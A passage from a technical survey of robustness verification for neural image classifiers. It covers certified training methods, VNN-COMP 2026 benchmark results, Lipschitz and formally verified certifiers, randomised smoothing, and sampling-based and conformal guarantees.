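- MTL-IBP runs an attack as well, and combines the loss at the adversarial input with the interval loss.

The MTL-IBP loss is

w·(interval loss) + (1 − w)·(attack loss)

where w is between 0 and 1. The attack loss is at most the true worst-case loss in the ball, because the attack may miss the worst input. The interval loss is at least the true worst case. A mixture can come closer to the truth than either, and developers can adjust w to trade accuracy for certifiability. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the ability to cover this whole range as crucial to the success of such losses. Neither SABR's loss nor MTL-IBP's is a sound bound, but it doesn't have to be, because a complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN checks the finished network.

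Kaulen and colleagues tuned four of these methods, using 300 training runs per method on each task, and found less progress than earlier papers had suggested. Those papers had compared new methods with poorly tuned versions of old ones. At an ε of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR and MTL-IBP were the best. At 8/255, the four methods performed similarly, and plain interval training was among the best for users who prioritise accuracy on unaltered images.

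Researchers commonly chose their training settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images to choose the settings, every method's results on CIFAR-10 were worse. Published certified accuracies are therefore probably somewhat higher than the networks would achieve on new images, even though each proof is valid.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Intervals are among the loosest bounds available, so it would seem better to train with tighter ones. In practice, the opposite often happens. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with five relaxations at an L∞ distance of 0.3. They measured tightness on an ordinary network, by how many images each relaxation could certify over a range of distances:

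| Relaxation used in training | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox, a hybrid of intervals and linear formulas | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| Intervals, with CROWN for the last layer | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ, with parallel upper and lower lines | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox did worse than intervals, but the problem must lie in the training rather than in tight bounds themselves. hBox is provably at least as tight as intervals on every network, so it can certify every image that intervals can. This holds even for the best network that interval training could produce, so a perfect training procedure would do at least as well with hBox as with intervals.

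Jovanović and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that some tight bounds jump when the weights change slightly. Suppose a neuron's value z ranges from −1 to u. CROWN's lower line for ReLU(z) is 0 if u is at most 1, and z if u is larger. So when u rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the lower limit on the neuron's output drops from 0 to −1. Training adjusts weights by following the slope of the loss, and the slope on one side of a jump gives no information about the other side. hBox and both methods that use CROWN have such jumps, but intervals do not.

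The second cause is sensitivity. When a method substitutes formulas back through many layers, the loss can respond to small weight changes in a complicated, non-linear way, so a step that looks helpful may not be. This could explain the poor result for DeepZ, which isn't among the relaxations that Jovanović and colleagues found to be discontinuous. When they modified the relaxations, improving one property often made another worse.

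*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) changes the loss instead of the relaxation. It averages the loss over small random changes, which turns jumps into slopes that training can follow. With the smoothed loss, tight relaxations produced better networks in many settings than the leading methods of the time did with the same architecture. This supports the idea that the paradox comes from optimisation. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, however, interval bounds are still at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

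### Six networks from the 2026 competition

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 shows how well such networks perform and how hard they still are to verify. It uses six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP. Before the competition, the benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

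| Data and L∞ distance | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

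Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. At 8/255, the standard network's certified accuracy could rise to at most 36.83% even if every timeout turned out to be safe, so a better verifier would hardly help. The network misclassifies about 43% of the images outright, and about another 20% are classified correctly but have an adversarial example within the ball. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy but may be the more robust of the two, because its certified accuracy could be as high as 74.61% if every timeout turned out to be safe, compared with 72.62% for the standard network.

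The competition used only 60 images, ten per network, and deliberately included difficult ones. Three of each ten had timed out in the earlier run, and another three had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN's score of 38 out of 60 reflects this selection, as it had settled 95% of the full set.

Certifying networks like these takes a lot of computation. In a separate set of experiments at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their best MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 hours for those trained with SABR. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut this to 208 and 227 hours without changing which settings came out best. They recommend training networks that take less computation to verify, rather than running verifiers longer to certify a few more images.

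### The price in accuracy

Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers get more than 95% of test images right. The benchmark's standard network for 8/255 gets 57% right, even when the images are unperturbed. The drop in accuracy is smaller at 2/255, but the error rate is still at least three times that of an ordinary network.

Adversarial training, which uses attacks but no bounds, reduces accuracy much less, though it does not prove robustness. Brau and colleagues report that the best such network resists known attacks on 74% of CIFAR-10 images, about twice the certified accuracy of the benchmark's networks at the same distance of 8/255. That network's developers used 300 million generated images. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 74% is only an upper limit on the share of images that are truly robust, but a gap of almost 40 points is too large for weak attacks alone to explain. Some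 of it probably comes from certified training itself, which sacrifices some robustness to make the rest provable. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) found that tuning losses such as MTL-IBP for tight interval bounds can greatly reduce resistance to attacks, while tuning the same losses for resistance can increase it.

Lipschitz networks give up less accuracy at small distances. Their results are for L2 balls, which makes them hard to compare with those of interval training, but a rough comparison is possible at one distance. An L2 ball of radius 108/255 around a CIFAR-10 image contains every image in which no value changes by more than 1.95/255, so LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% at that radius also holds for an L∞ distance just below 2/255. The best interval-trained network in the benchmark reaches 66.04% at 2/255, but its ordinary accuracy is nine points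 lower than LipNeXt's. LipNeXt also had extra training images and hundreds of millions of parameters. Certifying an image with LipNeXt takes one run of the network, while α,β-CROWN may need many minutes.

At 8/255, the L2 ball would need a radius of about 443/255, roughly four times the largest that Hu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.

### A certifier with its own proof

A Lipschitz certificate takes so little computation that the program computing it can be short, which makes it practical to verify the program too. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools prove that a program meets its specification. Dafny has checked both stages of the certifier, which computes the Lipschitz constants once, then certifies an output only if the gap to every other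 class is more than the relevant constant times ε.

For each pair of classes, the certifier multiplies the Lipschitz constants of all layers but the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows of weights in the last layer. The product limits how fast the gap between the two scores can change. This limit is never looser than the sum of separate limits for each score, which Leino and colleagues use in their simplest formula.

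While designing their program, Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the original software for globally robust networks. It could compute far too small a constant for some networks with small weights, it certified outputs in which all classes had the same score, and rounding could reduce a constant to zero. To demonstrate the first flaw, they altered the weights of an ordinary MNIST network without meaningfully changing its behaviour. The software then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 distance of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

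Tobler and colleagues had to prepare the weights deliberately, so their demonstration doesn't show that the 63% published in 2021 was wrong. It does show that this software's certificates can't be trusted for a network supplied by a stranger. They reported the two programming errors to the developers.

Another weakness is in the algorithm itself. Many certifiers estimate a layer's constant by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the layer's matrix and its transpose to a vector and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. For a matrix that triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, starting from (1, 1) gives an estimate of 2.24, then 2.98, and never more than the true constant of 3. Stopping early therefore gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. The Dafny program uses a slower method that approaches the constant from above,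 so it is safe to stop at any point.

The Dafny program calculates with exact fractions, which rules out rounding errors in the certifier. The network it certifies still runs with rounded numbers, and the program handles only fully connected ReLU networks. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt, a larger Lipschitz network, in 16-bit arithmetic and approximate most weight updates, restoring the matrices to orthogonality after each pass through the data. Brau and colleagues point out that the validity of the network's Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic used throughout training as well as on the final certification step.

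## Guarantees from random sampling

The verifiers described so far analyse a network's weights, so they scale poorly to very large networks or need specially trained ones. Random sampling only requires running the network, so it works for networks of any size and architecture. But every guarantee it gives has some chance of being wrong, and many allow a small share of inputs to fail even when the guarantee is correct.

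### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a tester draws n independent random inputs from a region and the network handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). When p is ln(1/d)/n or more, that chance is at most d. The tester can therefore conclude, with confidence 1 − d, that

failure rate < ln(1/d)/n

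Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million with 99.9% confidence takes ln(1000) × 1,000,000 inputs, or about 6.9 million. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% only doubles this number, but showing that the rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many inputs. The number of inputs needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of dimensions.

A low failure rate is a much weaker guarantee than local robustness, because an attacker can search for the rare failures. Suppose a classifier takes 784 pixels as input and, at the centre of an L∞ ball of radius ε, the right class leads by 100ε. Raising any pixel reduces the lead by as much as the pixel rises. If a tester changes every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, the changes mostly cancel out, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 16ε. A random change therefore closes the lead only about three times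 in ten billion. A sample of 6.9 million would almost certainly contain no failures, and the tester would correctly report a failure rate below one in a million. But an attacker can flip the class by raising every pixel by 0.13ε.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier so that sampling can also protect against attackers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to give when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each coordinate of x.

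If f gives class A to a noisy copy of x with probability at least p, where p is more than one half, then g returns A for every input within an L2 distance of

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(k) is the probability that a normal random variable is less than k standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

The formula works because moving x also moves its cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. The worst case is a classifier f with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the change, so that the copies f gets wrong all lie on the side towards which x moves. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of A drops no further for any other f. Even in this case, a change of length ‖δ‖ lowers the probability of A only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half when ‖δ‖ < R. The proof assumes nothing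 about f, so f can be a network of any size.

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph as a dog. With 99.9% confidence, the true probability that f labels a noisy copy as a dog is at least 89.7%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.26, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.26 = 0.63. If an attacker changes the photograph by an L2 distance of 0.5, f will still label at least 60% of the noisy copies as a dog on average.

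In practice, the certifier picks the likely winner from 100 copies, then estimates its probability p from 100,000 new ones. It abstains if the lower bound on p is not above one half. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even when all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is only d^(1/n), which is essentially the clean-sample bound. At 99.9% confidence, the largest possible radius is about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000.

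This certificate applies to g, not f, which may still have adversarial examples very close to x. It covers one ball at a time, with a chance of up to 0.1% that a misleading sample made the radius too large. Certifying 10,000 images could therefore produce about ten wrong radii.

No program can compute g exactly for a neural network, so a deployed system also has to estimate each prediction from a vote over noisy copies of the input, and it abstains when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force the system to abstain, even inside the certified radius, by altering an image until the vote is nearly tied. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, their system abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

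### Better base classifiers and noise levels

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues instead placed a denoiser in front of the classifier. Their denoiser is a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. The radius formula still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f.

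Denoising leaves errors of its own, and the classifier may never have seen images with such errors. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, therefore search for noise that makes the denoised image especially hard to classify, and train the classifier on the results. Certified accuracy on ImageNet has risen considerably since 2019:

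| L2 distance | Trained on noisy images, 2019 | Denoiser and fine-tuned classifier, 2022 method | Trained on hard denoised images, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

The 2019 figures come from 500 images. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 100, so their lead over the 2022 method at a distance of 0.5 is six images. Smoothing has a much larger lead over certificates based on Lipschitz constants. At a distance of 1, the 64% in the table is almost three times LipNeXt's 22.4%. But smoothing needs to run the network thousands of times per image instead of once, and sampling error can make its certificates wrong. In 2019, one certificate took 110 seconds on ImageNet and 15 seconds on CIFAR-10.

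Certifying large distances requires high noise, but high noise makes more images unrecognisable and so reduces accuracy. The best noise level differs from image to image, so choosing it separately for each one would help. However, an attacker's change to an image could also alter the level chosen, and the proof would then no longer apply.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed classifier to pick the noise level for each input from a short list. It certifies one radius within which the chosen noise level stays the same, and another within which the predicted class stays the same at that noise level. The final radius is the smaller of the two. The failure probabilities of the two certificates add up, so allowing each 0.05% keeps the total within 0.1%.

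At distances of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, this gave certified accuracies 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% higher, in relative terms, than earlier methods with adjustable noise. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report advantages of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at distances of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Their method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

### Why smoothing suits L2 better than L∞

The corners of an L∞ ball of radius r lie at an L2 distance of r√d from its centre, where d is the number of inputs. An L2 certificate of radius R therefore covers an L∞ ball of radius only R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers L∞ changes of about 2.3 brightness steps. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 inputs, the same radius covers only a third of a step.

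Certifying a common L∞ distance of 8/255 for images of that size would require an L2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, reaching that radius would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.2. That is more than three times the range from black to white and would hide almost all of the photograph.

Cohen and colleagues prove that for every change to x longer than R, some classifier would produce the same class probabilities at x, yet the change would flip g's prediction. Certifying anything outside the L2 ball therefore requires more information about f than the votes provide, or a different kind of noise.

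Higher resolution allows more noise because a classifier can average neighbouring pixels. Going from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels replaces each pixel with a block of 16, and averaging 16 independent noise values reduces their standard deviation by a factor of four. The classifier can tolerate four times as much noise, which makes the L2 radius four times as large. But √d also grows by a factor of four, so the L∞ radius stays the same at best.

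### Robustness over realistic inputs

Smoothing certifies one input at a time. Li and colleagues instead estimate robustness across a whole population of realistic inputs, which they describe with a probabilistic program. The program comes from earlier research on how people learn concepts and combines rules with random choices to generate handwritten characters in 50 classes. VHAGaR's thresholds, in contrast, hold for every possible image, including noise.

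The local failure rate of a generated character is the share of random changes within an L∞ ball that alter the network's prediction. The cumulative robustness curve plots, for every tolerance t, the share of characters whose local failure rate is at most t. A user can read off, for example, that 95% of characters have a failure rate of at most one in 100,000.

Plain sampling can't measure very low rates. A rate of 10^−10 produces one failure in ten billion tries on average, and that is for a single character. Multi-level splitting reaches such rates in stages:

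1. Generate 200 random changes to the character and compute, for each, the largest margin of any other class over the original prediction. A positive margin is a failure.
2. Keep the 20 changes with the highest margins, and take the lowest margin among them as the new threshold.
3. Make copies of these 20 and alter them at random, rejecting any alteration that falls below the threshold, until there are again 200 varied changes above it.
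4. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero.

Each stage keeps a tenth of the changes, so if ten stages are needed, the estimated failure rate is 0.1^10, or 10^−10. With the settings Li and colleagues used, the estimate takes roughly 20,000 runs of the network instead of billions.

That is still too slow for hundreds of characters, so they also use a shortcut. On a small ball, the margins roughly follow a normal distribution. If the original prediction leads by 12 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, a failure is six standard deviations from the mean and has a probability of about one in a billion. They apply splitting to some of the characters, fit a line that corrects the shortcut's estimates, and use the corrected estimates for the rest.

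They tested a network that ranks among the best at recognising these characters, on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Each row gives the average of 30 repetitions:

| Method | Characters | Time | Rate at most 10^−5 | Rate at most 10^−10 | Rate at most 10^−15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 | 123 min | 96.7% | – | – |
| Splitting only | 70 | 121 min | 94.9% | 87.6% | 76.4% |
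| Splitting on 60, shortcut for the rest | 800 | 115 min | 95.0% | 86.4% | 73.5% |

Plain sampling tested 100,000 random changes per character and found no failures rare enough to appear in the last two columns. With splitting, 18.5% of characters had a failure rate between 10^−15 and 10^−5. Most of these characters would pass a test of 100,000 random changes, even though the balls around them contain adversarial examples. Splitting can also collect those examples for adversarial training.

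The combined method is also the most consistent. At a tolerance of 10^−5, its results had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points across repetitions, compared with 4.5 for plain sampling. But they can still all be wrong in the same direction if the margins don't follow a normal distribution far from their average. Li and colleagues could check the shortcut only against splitting, because the true rates would take too long to compute.

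Estimating a share from 800 characters also introduces sampling error, even if every local rate is exact. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the estimate lies within 4.8 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. The results apply only to characters from this program. Handwriting is a favourable case because a program can build a character stroke by stroke, whereas a program for street scenes would be much harder to write.

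### Conformal verification

Conformal methods use samples to choose a set of outputs and bound how often a new output will fall outside it. They give each sampled output a score, such as its distance from a central output, and take the ℓ-th smallest of the m scores as the limit. The coverage is the probability that the output for a new input from the same distribution as the samples has a score within this limit.

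The coverage depends on which samples happened to come up, so the full guarantee contains two probabilities. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, state it as

Pr[ Pr[new score ≤ limit] > 1 − ε ] > 1 − B

where B is the value at 1 − ε of the cumulative beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ. In this formula, ε is the allowed share of outputs beyond the limit and not the radius of a ball. The inner probability concerns the new input and the outer one concerns the samples.

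With 8,000 samples and the second-highest score as the limit, the coverage is at least 99.9% with 99.7% confidence. If the limit is the highest score, B becomes (1 − ε)^m, the chance of a clean sample given at the start of this section, and about 5,800 samples would give the same guarantee. Using the second-highest score takes more samples but makes the limit less sensitive to a single extreme output. Scenario optimisation, which engineers use to check controllers, is closely related, and *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that conformal problems can be reduced to it.

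Hashemi and colleagues apply the method to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, for example to mark the road in a street scene. One of their networks labels 691,200 pixels. Separate guarantees with a failure probability of even 0.1% per pixel would not give a guarantee for the whole image, because the probabilities could add up to far more than 100%. Using a single score for the entire output avoids this problem.

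The simplest version produces a box around the outputs, which is often too loose. To get a tighter set, Hashemi and colleagues run the network on 4,000 random alterations of an image and take the convex hull of compressed versions of the outputs. They then run it on 8,000 new alterations, measure how far each output lies from its nearest point in the hull, and use conformal inference to decide how much to enlarge the hull. A pixel counts as robust if its original class scores higher than every other class throughout the enlarged set.

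The tests used networks for lung X-rays, eye scans and street scenes, with 5 to 15 million parameters. Each analysis took 6 to 18 minutes on average and gave the 99.9% coverage described above. A test on a street-scene network with 66 million parameters used the simple box and 99% coverage, and took 3.5 minutes. An earlier version of the method, which had to bound a small substitute network exactly, ran out of time or memory on perturbations this large.

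Two Vanderbilt University verifiers in VNN-COMP 2026, NNV and its successor n2v, also include conformal methods. NNV's developers use these methods because they scale better to large networks and inputs, but acknowledge that the guarantees are only probabilistic. The competition scores answers based on samples the same as answers based on proofs. NNV reported that 1,028 properties held and n2v reported 632, but Ladner and colleagues don't say how many of these answers came from conformal methods. Neither verifier had a recorded error, though a lack of recorded errors is weak evidence of soundness.

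### When is a sampled guarantee enough?

The case for sampling is strongest when exact methods fail and nobody is choosing the inputs to cause harm. Hashemi and colleagues argue that exact verifiers can't handle segmentation networks, so in practice the alternative to sampling is no guarantee. If the main threat is sensor noise and the samples reproduce that noise well, a failure rate is what an engineer needs to know. However, α,β-CROWN's results on VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, show that size alone doesn't rule out exact methods.

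The guarantee depends on the sampling distribution, which can leave out even ordinary events. For example, if a tester darkens 300 colour values in an image, each by an independent random share of the allowed maximum, the central limit theorem implies that the average darkening is between 45% and 55% of the maximum in about 99.7% of samples. A real shadow could darken all 300 values by the full amount, but the tester would almost certainly never draw a similar sample. Coverage of 99.9% on these samples therefore gives almost no evidence about how the network handles shadows.

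A modest mismatch between the sampling distribution and the distribution of inputs in use can raise the failure rate only by a limited factor. For example, if no set of inputs is more than ten times as likely in use as in sampling, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in sampling. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who deliberately picks a bad input.

Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because the defender draws the noise. The 0.1% chance of error comes from the certifier's own random draws. If the radius is right, the guarantee covers every change within that radius, including the worst one an attacker can find. However, the method certifies a smoothed classifier instead of the original network, needs thousands of runs per certificate and gives very small radii in L∞ distance.

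Li and colleagues argue that rare failures are tolerable because smoothing, which adds noise to inputs, can remove adversarial examples that are rare enough. The radius formula supports this for Gaussian noise. If f fails on at most one noisy copy in 100,000, the smoothed classifier is robust out to about 4.3σ. But they measured failures under uniform noise in an L∞ ball, so the rates in their curve don't translate directly into certified radii.
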